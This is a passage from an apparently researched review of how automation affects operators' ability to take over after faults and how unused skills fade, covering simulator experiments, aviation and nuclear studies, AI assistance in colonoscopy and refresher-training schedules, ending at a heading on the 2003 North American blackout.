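Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, measured the trade-off in seconds. They work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, and built a simulation of an imaginary chemical plant with seven processes to keep within limits. Sixteen employees of the laboratory operated it, four of whom had worked as process operators before. After a day of training, each returned for four sessions and spent twenty minutes per session with each of four arrangements:

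- manual control of everything
- advice, in which the software proposed a correction and the participant confirmed or dismissed it
- delegation, in which the participant could hand over groups of processes to the software and take them back
- full automation, which the participant watched and could override

Each twenty-minute run included two changes to a customer's order and two faults. In some faults, a pump's flow began to fall without an explicit warning. The main measure was how long at least one process was outside its limits.

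| Arrangement | Seconds out of range in the minute after an ordinary change | Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Advice | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Delegation | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Full automation | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The ranking of the levels of automation almost completely reversed after a fault. Full automation was best after an ordinary change but worst after a fault, when the plant spent nearly three times as long out of range as it did under manual control. Delegation, which Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped would avoid this trade-off, came close to full automation in routine performance but was worse than advice after a fault. They concluded that situation awareness also suffered under high automation, but the average score on their question about which processes were out of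 range was 6.92 out of 7, which left little room for differences.

In the minute before an ordinary change, the plant was out of range for 5.9 seconds under manual control and 0.2 seconds under full automation. Automation thus reduced the time out of range by 5.7 seconds in a minute of quiet running and increased it by 10.9 seconds in the minute after a fault, so two quiet minutes made up for one fault. The experiment therefore doesn't show that manual control is safer overall. Automation is the better choice for a plant where a second out of range is equally harmful at any time. The extra time out of range after a fault matters for a plant where those seconds are much more dangerous than seconds at other times, as the higher rate of shutdowns suggests they can be. Le Blanc and colleagues also made manual control deliberately difficult, with many actions a minute, so the benefit of automation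 may be larger here than in a slow process such as filling a reservoir.

Differences between participants were as large as the effect of the automation. The best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range after a fault and the worst averaged 35. If real operators vary nearly as much, a company that tests one good crew learns little about its other crews.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

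Most of this evidence comes from people who don't operate plants for a living. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and only three experiments used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. The data came from an experiment run for other purposes in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

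Eight crews of three worked with four versions of a computerised procedure system, ranging from manual to highly automated. They first tested the plant's pressure relief system, which meant opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The software could not go on to its next step, and the crew was expected to close a separate block valve. Later the experimenters added a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Each event brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve became a problem again.

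Jamieson and Skraaning found no reliable difference in performance or workload between crews with more and less automation when the valve stuck. According to the lumberjack effect, the crews with more automation should have handled it worse. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

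Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, and gave five reasons. One was that the valve failed but the procedure software didn't. More software for handling faults could easily help a crew handle them better, as long as the software keeps working. In their view, a proper test would have switched the software off or had it recommend a wrong step. They also pointed out that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only one side of the trade-off.

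Wickens and colleagues' criticism of the awareness measure is harder to answer. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared the ratings with those of plant specialists. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. A rating given at the end also reflects whatever the crew worked out during the scenario. The experimenters replied that freezing the simulation disrupts realistic work, and that no awareness measure has been validated well enough for process control. They added that the meta-analysis had itself used indirect signs of awareness, such as whether people followed wrong advice. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but a rating of importance still doesn't show that crews knew the state of the plant. The reported rise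 in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

The number of crews matters because the main finding is that there was no difference. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is at least about 1.16 times its own standard deviation. If the extra delay caused by automation varied between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the study would probably detect an average delay of 70 seconds but could easily miss one of 30 seconds, which could be decisive in some emergencies.

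Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), a point-by-point response. They accepted that statistical power might have been low and analysed a larger data set, which added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. Again they found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this analysis at 0.94, although that figure depends on the size of effect the analyst wants to detect. The larger analysis makes a big effect in this setting unlikely, but it doesn't address the objection that the software never failed.

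Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought that the study gave too little weight to the operators' own views. With more automation, the operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble with being out of the loop, and both trends were statistically clear. The experimenters suggested that the operators may have been unfamiliar with the software or disliked it. Either is possible after a few hours with a new system. Still, a company whose operators gave such ratings would have good reason to test those operators before relying on them as a backup.

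*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's presentation of four studies from realistic simulators, describes another, earlier nuclear experiment, which tested automated procedures in a simulator of the French electricity company EDF. This one did measure routine performance, which improved with automation, while awareness, workload and performance after failures didn't change. But the participants were mostly engineers working alone, they could ignore the software, and the reported statistics imply that there were only six of them.

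In another of the four studies, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. Plant specialists searched the recordings for moments when crews had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. Closer analysis showed none of the expected harm to performance.

In the remaining study, from 1998, researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation, using logs of what the controllers, protection systems and operators had done. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they calculated the automation index. Levels of automation are harder to define in a real plant than in a laboratory task with four fixed levels, because a plant has hundreds of automatic devices that switch in and out as conditions change. There may therefore be no clear answer to whether a plant as a whole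 has passed the point at which automation becomes harmful.

Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. The student experiments show that automation can make people worse at taking over, while the nuclear studies give some reason to think that trained crews with good displays and procedures can avoid much of the harm. An operating company can't tell from these studies which result applies to its own control room.

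### What counts as an automation failure

The objection that only the valve had failed led to a wider debate about which failures experimenters should study. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out, and proposed a classification with three main groups. Elementary failures are faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Systemic failures occur when something the automation depends on goes wrong, such as a sensor that gives it false readings. Breakdowns of interaction occur when the automation doesn't suit the people using it, for instance because it has modes they can't see.

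The stuck level sensor in the water network is a systemic failure. The controller does what its programmer intended, but from the operator's point of view the automation has failed, because the pump is off and the reservoir is emptying. The stuck relief valve was also a legitimate test on this definition, because the procedure software could not continue. One of the study's sharpest critics accepted this in 2024 but still objected to the number of crews and the awareness measure.

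Few experiments test systemic failures. In a review of 93 studies of automated driving, published in the same exchange, only two did. In most, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode of operation, and many tested similar takeover situations. When the car alerts the driver to take over, the experiment mainly measures how fast the driver responds, whereas an operator with a stuck sensor must first discover that something is wrong. Seeing the problem and understanding it may be the hardest of the six conditions for an intervention to meet in a control room, and an experiment in which the automation signals its own failure leaves them largely untested.

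Other researchers doubted that the classification would help much, and several noted that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different types. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is working as designed. An operator facing an emptying reservoir needs a screen that makes the missing inflow obvious, but doesn't need to know the type of failure.

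### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Researchers call this kind of design automation transparency. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. In human factors research, it usually means that people can observe the automation's goals, activities and effects. In fields such as remote control and computer networks, it means that the technology works so smoothly that people don't notice it. A supplier who offers a utility "transparent" automation could mean either, and the second kind would leave operators with less information.

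*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope nuclear simulator experiments that tested the first kind with licensed crews. In two, the displays showed the activity of devices that control or protect individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks (which block an action when it would be unsafe), and performance improved. In the third, software carried out procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit didn't reappear.

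The successful displays address the problem of the heated tank by showing what the controller is doing. For the tank, this takes one easily understood number, the heater setting. Software that works through a long procedure has goals, conditions and intermediate steps, and it is less obvious which of them an operator needs to see. A different design might have done better in the third experiment, but given its result, a company shouldn't assume that a status panel for its new software will help as much as a better display of its valves and controllers.

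Evidence from other fields is also mixed. A leading design model, developed by US military researchers for software agents, recommends showing three layers of information: the software's current aim, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate the model and found that performance improved in some experiments but not in others, while the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also applied the model inconsistently, sometimes placing the same information in different layers, so it is hard to tell whether the model or a particular screen caused a disappointing result. Other reviews, however, report that transparency can improve both awareness and recovery from failures.

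Even a good display helps only if somebody looks at it. The water company could plot the reservoir level expected from the flow meters beside the level reported by the sensor. The two lines would separate by about eight percentage points an hour, so an operator who checked every two hours would see a gap of up to 16 points at the first check and could act with eight hours of water left. An operator who had stopped checking would need an alarm on the gap, which the company could set at ten points so that it sounded after about 75 minutes.

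### Spells of manual control

Another remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time, as Bainbridge suggested. Experimenters have mostly tested this within a single session. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people performed a simulated control task while watching a gauge. The experimenters switched the task between manual and automated control and varied the share of time it was automated from none to all.

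The share of automated time had little effect on situation awareness or performance on the main task, and the level of automation mattered more. The share of automated time did strongly affect how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge. These results suggest that switching pumps to manual for part of each shift may not make operators noticeably more aware of the network for the rest of the shift, and that they will probably have less attention for other things while running the pumps by hand.

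Bainbridge, however, wanted operators to take manual control regularly so that they would keep their skill over months and years. An experiment of this kind can't show whether such practice works, because people who learned a task the same week have had no time to lose the skill. The result is still a reason to doubt that short spells of manual control prevent inattention.

Letting operators decide when to take manual control is simpler than a schedule. Le Blanc and colleagues tested roughly this in their delegation arrangement, where participants could keep as many processes under manual control as they wished. After a fault, these participants did worse than people who only received advice. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 students, had found no difference between the two arrangements. Operators who can choose may hand over most of the work when the automation is good,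 because that gives the best results on an ordinary day, though the night shift in Bainbridge's example may be an exception. A company that wants its staff to practise would be safer with a schedule.

### From automated procedures to AI advice

The earlier experiments mostly used conventional software with fixed rules, but developers of control-room tools are moving towards software that diagnoses a problem and recommends what to do. Skraaning and colleagues describe one family of such tools, computerised operator support systems, which Idaho National Laboratory has been developing for nuclear plants. The software quickly assesses the plant and recommends actions, which the operators carry out. In the four-stage description of automation, the software takes over the analysis and part of the choice of action, so it is close to the boundary where the meta-analysis found the most harm.

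Of these experiments, the advice arrangement in the Idaho experiment is closest to using AI as an adviser. The software displayed a proposed solution with an estimate of the time left, and the participant confirmed or dismissed it. After a fault, the plant was out of range for 7.0 seconds, against 5.8 under manual control and 16.7 under full automation. This is encouraging for companies that want AI only to advise, but routine performance improved much less than with full automation. A company may be tempted to seek the larger improvement by later letting the software act on its own, and would then lose most of the protection against long disruptions after a fault.

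A more serious limit is that the faults in that experiment were mainly failures of equipment or automatic control, so the results provide little evidence about advice that is plausible but wrong. The main figure in the meta-analysis doesn't cover such advice either, because its measure of return to manual control included only complete breakdowns, in which people had to resume the task themselves. The researchers counted following wrong advice without noticing as poor situation awareness. The correlation of −0.294 is therefore more relevant to AI advice, but it combines responses to wrong advice with questionnaires and several other measures, and five of the eleven experiments behind it had a negative result.

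AI probably gives wrong advice more often than it stops working. Operators can easily notice when a model has stopped, but a wrong answer about an unusual situation may appear in the same format as a correct one. The experiment with clinicians mentioned earlier suggests that adding a simple explanation to the advice won't necessarily solve this. A useful control-room test would include wrong recommendations among many good ones and measure how often crews caught them, how long this took, and whether they could then find the right action themselves.

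Experience could help operators to recognise bad advice. In aviation and defence, researchers have seen people learn the conditions in which a system is unreliable and watch it more closely in those conditions. Most experiments give participants no chance to learn this because the failures occur at random. Real operators may therefore do better than participants, provided that the software's weaknesses stay the same long enough for operators to learn them. A supplier who updates an AI model every few months may fix some weaknesses and introduce others, and operators would have to start learning again without knowing that they needed to.

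### What a few hours in a simulator leave out

The Idaho participants faced two faults every twenty minutes, a rate of 48 per eight-hour shift. In the earlier example of a well-automated plant, each crew handled one disturbance every two and a half years. Participants who expect trouble every few minutes watch closely, so such an experiment probably underestimates how long a real crew would take to notice a fault. Research on monitoring supports this, since people often detect the first failure of an automated system poorly and later ones better. Critics of the nuclear study made the same point about its crews, who met a stuck relief valve in every scenario. The experimenters answered that the crews still varied widely in whether and when they thought of closing the block valve. This variation shows that the task remained difficult, but not that the crews were surprised.

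Repeated faults also give people practice. In the Idaho experiment, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though everyone had trained to competence beforehand. That 7-second improvement is nearly two-thirds of the 10.9-second difference between manual control and full automation. An average over all four days therefore describes people who were getting better at dealing with faults, whereas the operators of a reliable plant may be losing that skill because they have few faults to practice on.

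Other features of experiments make performance look worse than it would be in practice. Students have only a shallow mental model of the system, don't know its history, have no colleagues to ask, and face no serious consequences if they fail. A licensed crew has years of experience and regular training. Another possible explanation for the nuclear results is that training had already protected the crews from the harm automation would otherwise have done. If so, the results wouldn't apply to a water company that gives its operators no simulator training.

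Short experiments mainly measure what automation does to attention and awareness over minutes or hours. They can't show the gradual loss of a skill that participants acquired the same week, or what happens when the last people who ran a plant by hand retire. They also can't easily show how operators' checking habits change after a thousand correct recommendations. A better experiment would let crews work with the automation for months and then make it fail once, without warning. But only the first failure would surprise a crew in this way, so a study with eight crews would yield eight observations.

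## Experiments and field measurements on how unused skills fade

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill, or of access to it, after a period without use. Researchers measure how fast it happens by training people, leaving them without practice for weeks or months, and then testing them again. Bainbridge expected automation to cause skill decay in operators, but she had little data on how fast it happens or how much skill a short exercise can restore.

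### Lost, or only hard to recall

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, explain skill decay with the New Theory of Disuse, by the psychologists R. A. Bjork and E. L. Bjork. According to this theory, knowledge and skills stay in long-term memory once learned, but their retrieval strength, which is how easily a person can recall them at a given moment, changes. Retrieval strength falls when newer or more often used knowledge competes with the old, and when the cues that used to prompt the memory have changed.

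Suppose the water company replaces its control panels with touch screens but keeps one old panel at the pump as a backup. A technician using the old panel may recall the touch-screen steps instead, because they are more recent. The old steps are still in memory, and a few minutes with the written procedure could bring them back.

If the theory is right, a refresher (an exercise to restore an unused skill) can be much shorter than the original training, because it only has to restore access to the skill. During a failure, however, it matters little whether the skill is lost or just hard to recall, because the reservoir keeps emptying while the technician tries to remember.

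### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. There was practically no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

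A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedural skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator who hasn't started a pump by hand for nine months may therefore still be fairly quick but make more mistakes, which a supervisor who only times the start could miss.

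These are averages over very different tasks, few of which resemble control-room work. The meta-analysis identified task type, task complexity and occasional chances to perform the task as possible reasons why some skills fade faster than others.

### Hand skills and keeping track

The difference between physical and cognitive skills is especially clear in flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures, remembering which steps they had completed, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

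Airline pilots fly all the time, but automation does much of the work, so their position is closer to that of a control room operator. Casner and colleagues used a NASA simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. In some flights the pilots steered without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. In others they navigated by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally follows the whole route. All 16 had learned beacon navigation thoroughly but no longer practised it.

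The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. A copilot working with the experimenters carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

| Task | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand on arrival | Off course | 1 of 48 assignments (2%) |
| Steering by hand on arrival | Over 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments (10%) |
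| Steering by hand on arrival | Over 10 knots from the assigned speed | 7 of 48 assignments (15%) |
| Navigating without the computer | Missed an assigned altitude | 5 of 32 assignments (16%) |
| Navigating without the computer | Went below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots (19%) |
| Navigating without the computer | Did not set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots (25%) |
| Navigating without the computer | Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots (38%) |
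| Navigating without the computer | Misplaced the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots (44%) |
| Faulty altimeter | Did not check the other altimeters | 5 of 16 pilots (31%) |
| Faulty altimeter | Followed it away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots (75%) |
| Faulty heading indicator | Did not diagnose the fault | 7 of 16 pilots (44%) |
| False airspeed on all indicators | Slowed until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 pilots (94%) |

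The pilots steered reasonably well by hand. With the autopilot on, the corresponding rates on arrival were 0%, 2% and 8%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when they abandoned a landing, a busy phase of flight in which they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying arrangements.

The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a navigation error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

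When instruments failed, the pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but often didn't take the next step. Five never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed indicator was wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times. Pilots who sometimes practised handling puzzling readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

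About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with full automation and 7% when they steered without any aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Alternatively, some pilots may concentrate less well than others, which would cause both the wandering and the errors.

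The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good the same pilots had been years earlier. Some of the errors may be due to the difficulty of the task or the unhelpful copilot. The case for skill decay depends on the match with the 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after a break.

The results are still bad news for control rooms, because operators depend more on the cognitive skills than pilots do. A pilot steers continuously by hand, while an operator who takes over a plant mostly carries out separate steps in a set order, follows several slowly changing quantities, and decides which readings to believe. The stuck level sensor in the water network is much like the faulty altimeter. An operator may well notice the flat line and can check it against the flow meters, but almost a third of these very experienced pilots didn't make the equivalent check. If a company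 tests only whether its staff can still open the valve smoothly, it is testing the skill most likely to have survived.

### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

Frank and Kluge compared ways of refreshing a skill in a simulated waste-water plant. They ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each, 240 in all, none of whom had done the task before. In week 1 the students spent two hours learning to start up the plant, a procedure with 13 basic steps such as setting valves, waiting for tanks to fill and switching on a heater. In week 2 they either had no refresher or spent about half an hour on one of three kinds:

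- practice, in which they started the plant four times and could use the manual
- a test, in which they had one chance to start it without help, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them
- mental rehearsal, in which they put steps in order, filled gaps and looked for errors on a computer without running the plant

In week 3 everyone had to start the plant again without help, and only the first attempt counted. In the first experiment, the start-up was always the same. In the second, the last steps depended on which of two temperatures was reached, and in the third, the students had to carry out two sequences at once. The table gives the average number of mistakes in week 3, with the share of the possible maximum in brackets.

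| Start-up procedure | Possible mistakes | Practice | Test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 15 | 3.9 (26%) | 5.9 (39%) | 6.3 (42%) | 8.0 (53%) |
| Sequence with a condition | 19 | 6.7 (35%) | 11.4 (60%) | 11.4 (60%) | 12.7 (67%) |
| Two sequences at once | 21 | 7.4 (35%) | 10.1 (48%) | 9.0 (43%) | 13.4 (64%) |

At the end of training, students who received no refresher made 11%, 25% and 27% of the possible mistakes. Two weeks later they made more than half. The true loss of skill is probably somewhat smaller, because Frank and Kluge used each student's best of four attempts as the starting level and compared it with a single later attempt.

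Practice led to the fewest mistakes in all three experiments. When Frank and Kluge combined the data, practice was significantly better than the test, and the test and mental rehearsal did not differ. This went against the "testing effect", a finding from classroom research that recalling material strengthens memory more than studying it again. But the practice group started the plant four times in week 2 and the test group only once, so the comparison doesn't show that practice with a manual is better than the same amount of practice without one.

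Counting mistakes also gives an incomplete picture, because whether the plant starts matters more to an operating company. In the experiment with a condition, students who had taken the test and students who had rehearsed mentally made equally many mistakes, but those who had taken the test produced an average of 160 litres of purified gas, and those who had rehearsed mentally produced an average of less than one litre.

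Frank and Kluge nevertheless concluded that a test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although all three kinds took about half an hour in their experiments. A company with a simulator could reasonably prefer several practice runs and use a test to find out who needs them.

The results apply only partly to operators. These students were novices with two hours of training, and a skill somebody has used for years should last longer. On the other hand, the students had only two weeks to forget what they had learned. The experiments are good evidence that people can lose a start-up sequence quickly and that hands-on practice slows the loss, but they don't show how many mistakes an experienced operator would make after two years without using it.

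### What other refresher studies add

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 studies of complex cognitive skills, 28% of them from the process industry and 24% from the military. In the experiments among them, the period without practice averaged about 17 weeks and ranged from less than one week to 156 weeks. The standard deviation was 28 weeks, larger than the average, which means that a few very long periods pull the average up and most must have been shorter than 17 weeks.

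According to the review, even a minor refresher helps, though no refresher stops decay completely. Skills fade fastest when they consist of many separate steps that people must carry out in the right order and on time, as in a plant start-up. Factual knowledge lasts longer, so an operator could pass a written exam on the plant and still be unable to start it. Job experience slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. In one project, nobody could explain why the skill that faded most was a simple, standardised one that the operators had used more than any other and had practised again.

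A refresher also has to prepare people for failures that differ from the exercise. The review found that drilling a sequence until it becomes routine helps people retain it but doesn't necessarily help them in a new situation. Teaching how the parts of a system affect one another can help with both retention and new situations, if people have first mastered the basic steps. This supports Bainbridge's call for training in general strategies.

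Retention depended less on how closely a simulator looked like the real thing than on whether the exercise made people think about the task as they would at work. A small water company may therefore get much of the benefit from a basic computer model of its network, without building a replica control room.

Teams lose skills when their members do, and they also get worse at coordinating and sharing information. In one experiment, teams performed best after a break if their trainers had deliberately disrupted their routines during the original training. The review found no study of refresher training for whole teams on complex cognitive tasks. This is a serious gap because a crew usually handles a plant failure together.

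### Refreshers in two chemical companies

Few researchers have tested refresher training with people who work in industry. *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025) reports two attempts to do so in the German chemical industry, where such training is less common than in aviation or shipping.

The first took place at Merck KGaA and provided usable data from 24 trainee chemical technicians. They learned to make a reactive chemical in a virtual-reality copy of a plant, and about half of them repeated the emergency part of the exercise three and a half weeks later. Nearly three weeks after that, everyone faced the emergency again, with a container overheating and two minutes to prevent an explosion. Trainees who had done the refresher took 16 seconds on average, and the others took 38 seconds.

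This difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.036) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The refresher group also finished the whole emergency part faster, in about 10 minutes instead of 16. They made fewer errors on average (0.27 against 0.92), but the change in errors since the first session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.094). The groups did equally well on a knowledge test.

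The refresher used the same emergency as the final test, so the trainees may have remembered the answer. The final test also included a part of the exercise that the refresher had left out, and on that part the refresher group had not improved significantly more than the others. The study shows that practising an emergency again makes people faster in that emergency, but not that they would cope better with a different one. This is useful for a company that knows which emergencies to expect.

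The second attempt, at the company Covestro, concerned teamwork and involved 45 technicians and engineers who had taken a course on safety and communication about six months earlier. The refresher was a set of three half-hour games that they could play during a shift. In one, each player secretly put a black or white token into a bag to show whether they had ever made a particular mistake, and the group then discussed the result.

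Afterwards, the participants reported using the methods from the course about as often as before. Their average score on a test of judgement in risky situations also barely changed (2.36 out of 4 before, 2.35 after). The researchers took this as a sign that the refresher had kept the skills from fading, but they acknowledge that without a comparison group they can't know whether the skills would have faded without the refresher. They had planned a comparison group but dropped it because it didn't fit the shift schedule. Many questionnaires were also incomplete, so some results are based on about 20 people.

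The abstract of the journal article *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) describes the same studies more favourably. It reports fewer errors after the virtual-reality training and increases in teamwork behaviour and awareness. In the detailed figures in the German report, neither result is statistically significant. The Covestro study does show that a refresher can fit into shift work, and that its effect is hard to measure there.

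### Skills under AI assistance

Researchers have also begun to measure whether people lose skills when AI helps them. Some of the best data come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Colonoscopy suits these studies because doctors do it often and their success rate with and without AI is easy to calculate.

A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after AI became routine in their work. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or working conditions may also have changed between the two periods, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

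A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

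| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and, where necessary, patients. The less experienced doctors therefore hadn't lost skill, but they hadn't clearly learned anything lasting from the AI either.

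The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also did not measurably improve with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group was also still learning the job during the trial, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

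A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had AI from the start of their training later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

These studies leave open whether AI assistance erodes this skill. For operators, the nearest equivalent is software that highlights suspicious readings while a person continues to run the plant. The comparison no longer holds once the software also acts, because a doctor with AI still guides the camera through every examination and looks at every image, whereas an operator under closed-loop control may go months without making an adjustment. The Norwegian result is therefore no evidence that operators keep their skills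 under full automation. If the Polish decline is real, it is more worrying for these operators, because it happened to doctors who were still practising nearly the whole task.

Lost skill is also different from misplaced trust. In other experiments that Sánchez reviewed, doctors became much less accurate when the AI gave wrong suggestions. This can happen to people with intact skills on their first day of using the AI. To find out whether its operators are losing skills, a company has to test them with the AI switched off.

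### How often to retrain

None of the refresher experiments described here compared schedules over several years. The fading rates from the 2025 meta-analysis allow a rough calculation, though. Suppose that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training in 6.5 months, and that each refresher restores all of it. If the loss slows down over time, so that half of what remains disappears every 6.5 months, then after t months:

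share of the gain kept = 0.5^(t/6.5)

If the loss instead continues in a straight line, no skill is left after 13 months. A failure can come at any time between two refreshers, so the average skill level over the interval matters, as does the lowest level, just before the next refresher.

| Time between refreshers | Average share kept (halving) | Lowest share kept (halving) | Average share kept (straight line) | Lowest share kept (straight line) |
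|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 73% | 88% | 77% |
| 6 months | 74% | 53% | 77% | 54% |
| 12 months | 56% | 28% | 54% | 8% |
| 24 months | 36% | 8% | 27% | 0% |

The two curves give nearly the same estimates for intervals of up to six months. At a year, they give similar averages but different lowest points, and beyond that the result depends heavily on which curve is right. The data therefore support refreshing such a skill every few months if accuracy matters, though they don't show whether four months is better than six. They also give little reason to trust a skill that nobody has used for two years.

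How often crews need refreshers does not depend on how often the plant fails. A crew that meets a certain kind of failure once a decade needs them as often as one that meets it every year, if both are to be equally ready. Rarity affects only whether the refreshers are worth doing. With a refresher every six months, the first crew would do twenty for each real failure. At half an hour each, refreshers for four kinds of failure would take an operator four hours a year, plus the cost of the simulator and of people to cover the shift. That is a modest amount of time where a failure could cut off a town's water.

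The true figures could be higher or lower than those in the table. The meta-analysis covers skills that involve movement, and the cognitive skills an operator needs for diagnosis probably fade faster. But skills last longer when people spread their training over several occasions, so each refresher may slow the later loss, and a crew in its fifth year of refreshers might need fewer. The share of the training gain that operators keep also doesn't measure how often they can recover from a failure. An operator who has kept half of it may still handle every easy failure but no hard ones.

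Practising known failures on a fixed schedule would also do little for the pilots' weakest skill in the 747 simulator, working out what an unfamiliar set of readings means. The pilots who practised puzzling readings did no better, so repeating the same few faults twice a year is probably not enough. Operators need to practise on faults they haven't seen before, which means trainers have to keep inventing new ones.

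In some industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, rules set how often staff must retrain. In other industries, a company could estimate how often its operators need retraining by testing some of them three months after their last practice, others after six months and others after a year. The test should allow no warm-up and count only the first attempt, because an operator who starts the pump correctly on the second try has already begun to relearn. According to the meta-analysis, studies can confuse what people have retained with what they relearn during the test.

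## Accident investigations: when operators had to take over

Accident investigators study operators who, unlike participants in experiments, did not know they would be tested and whose decisions had real consequences. Investigators can often use recordings, computer logs and interviews to work out what the automation did, what the operators could see, and which of the six conditions for intervention were not met.

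### The North American blackout of 2003

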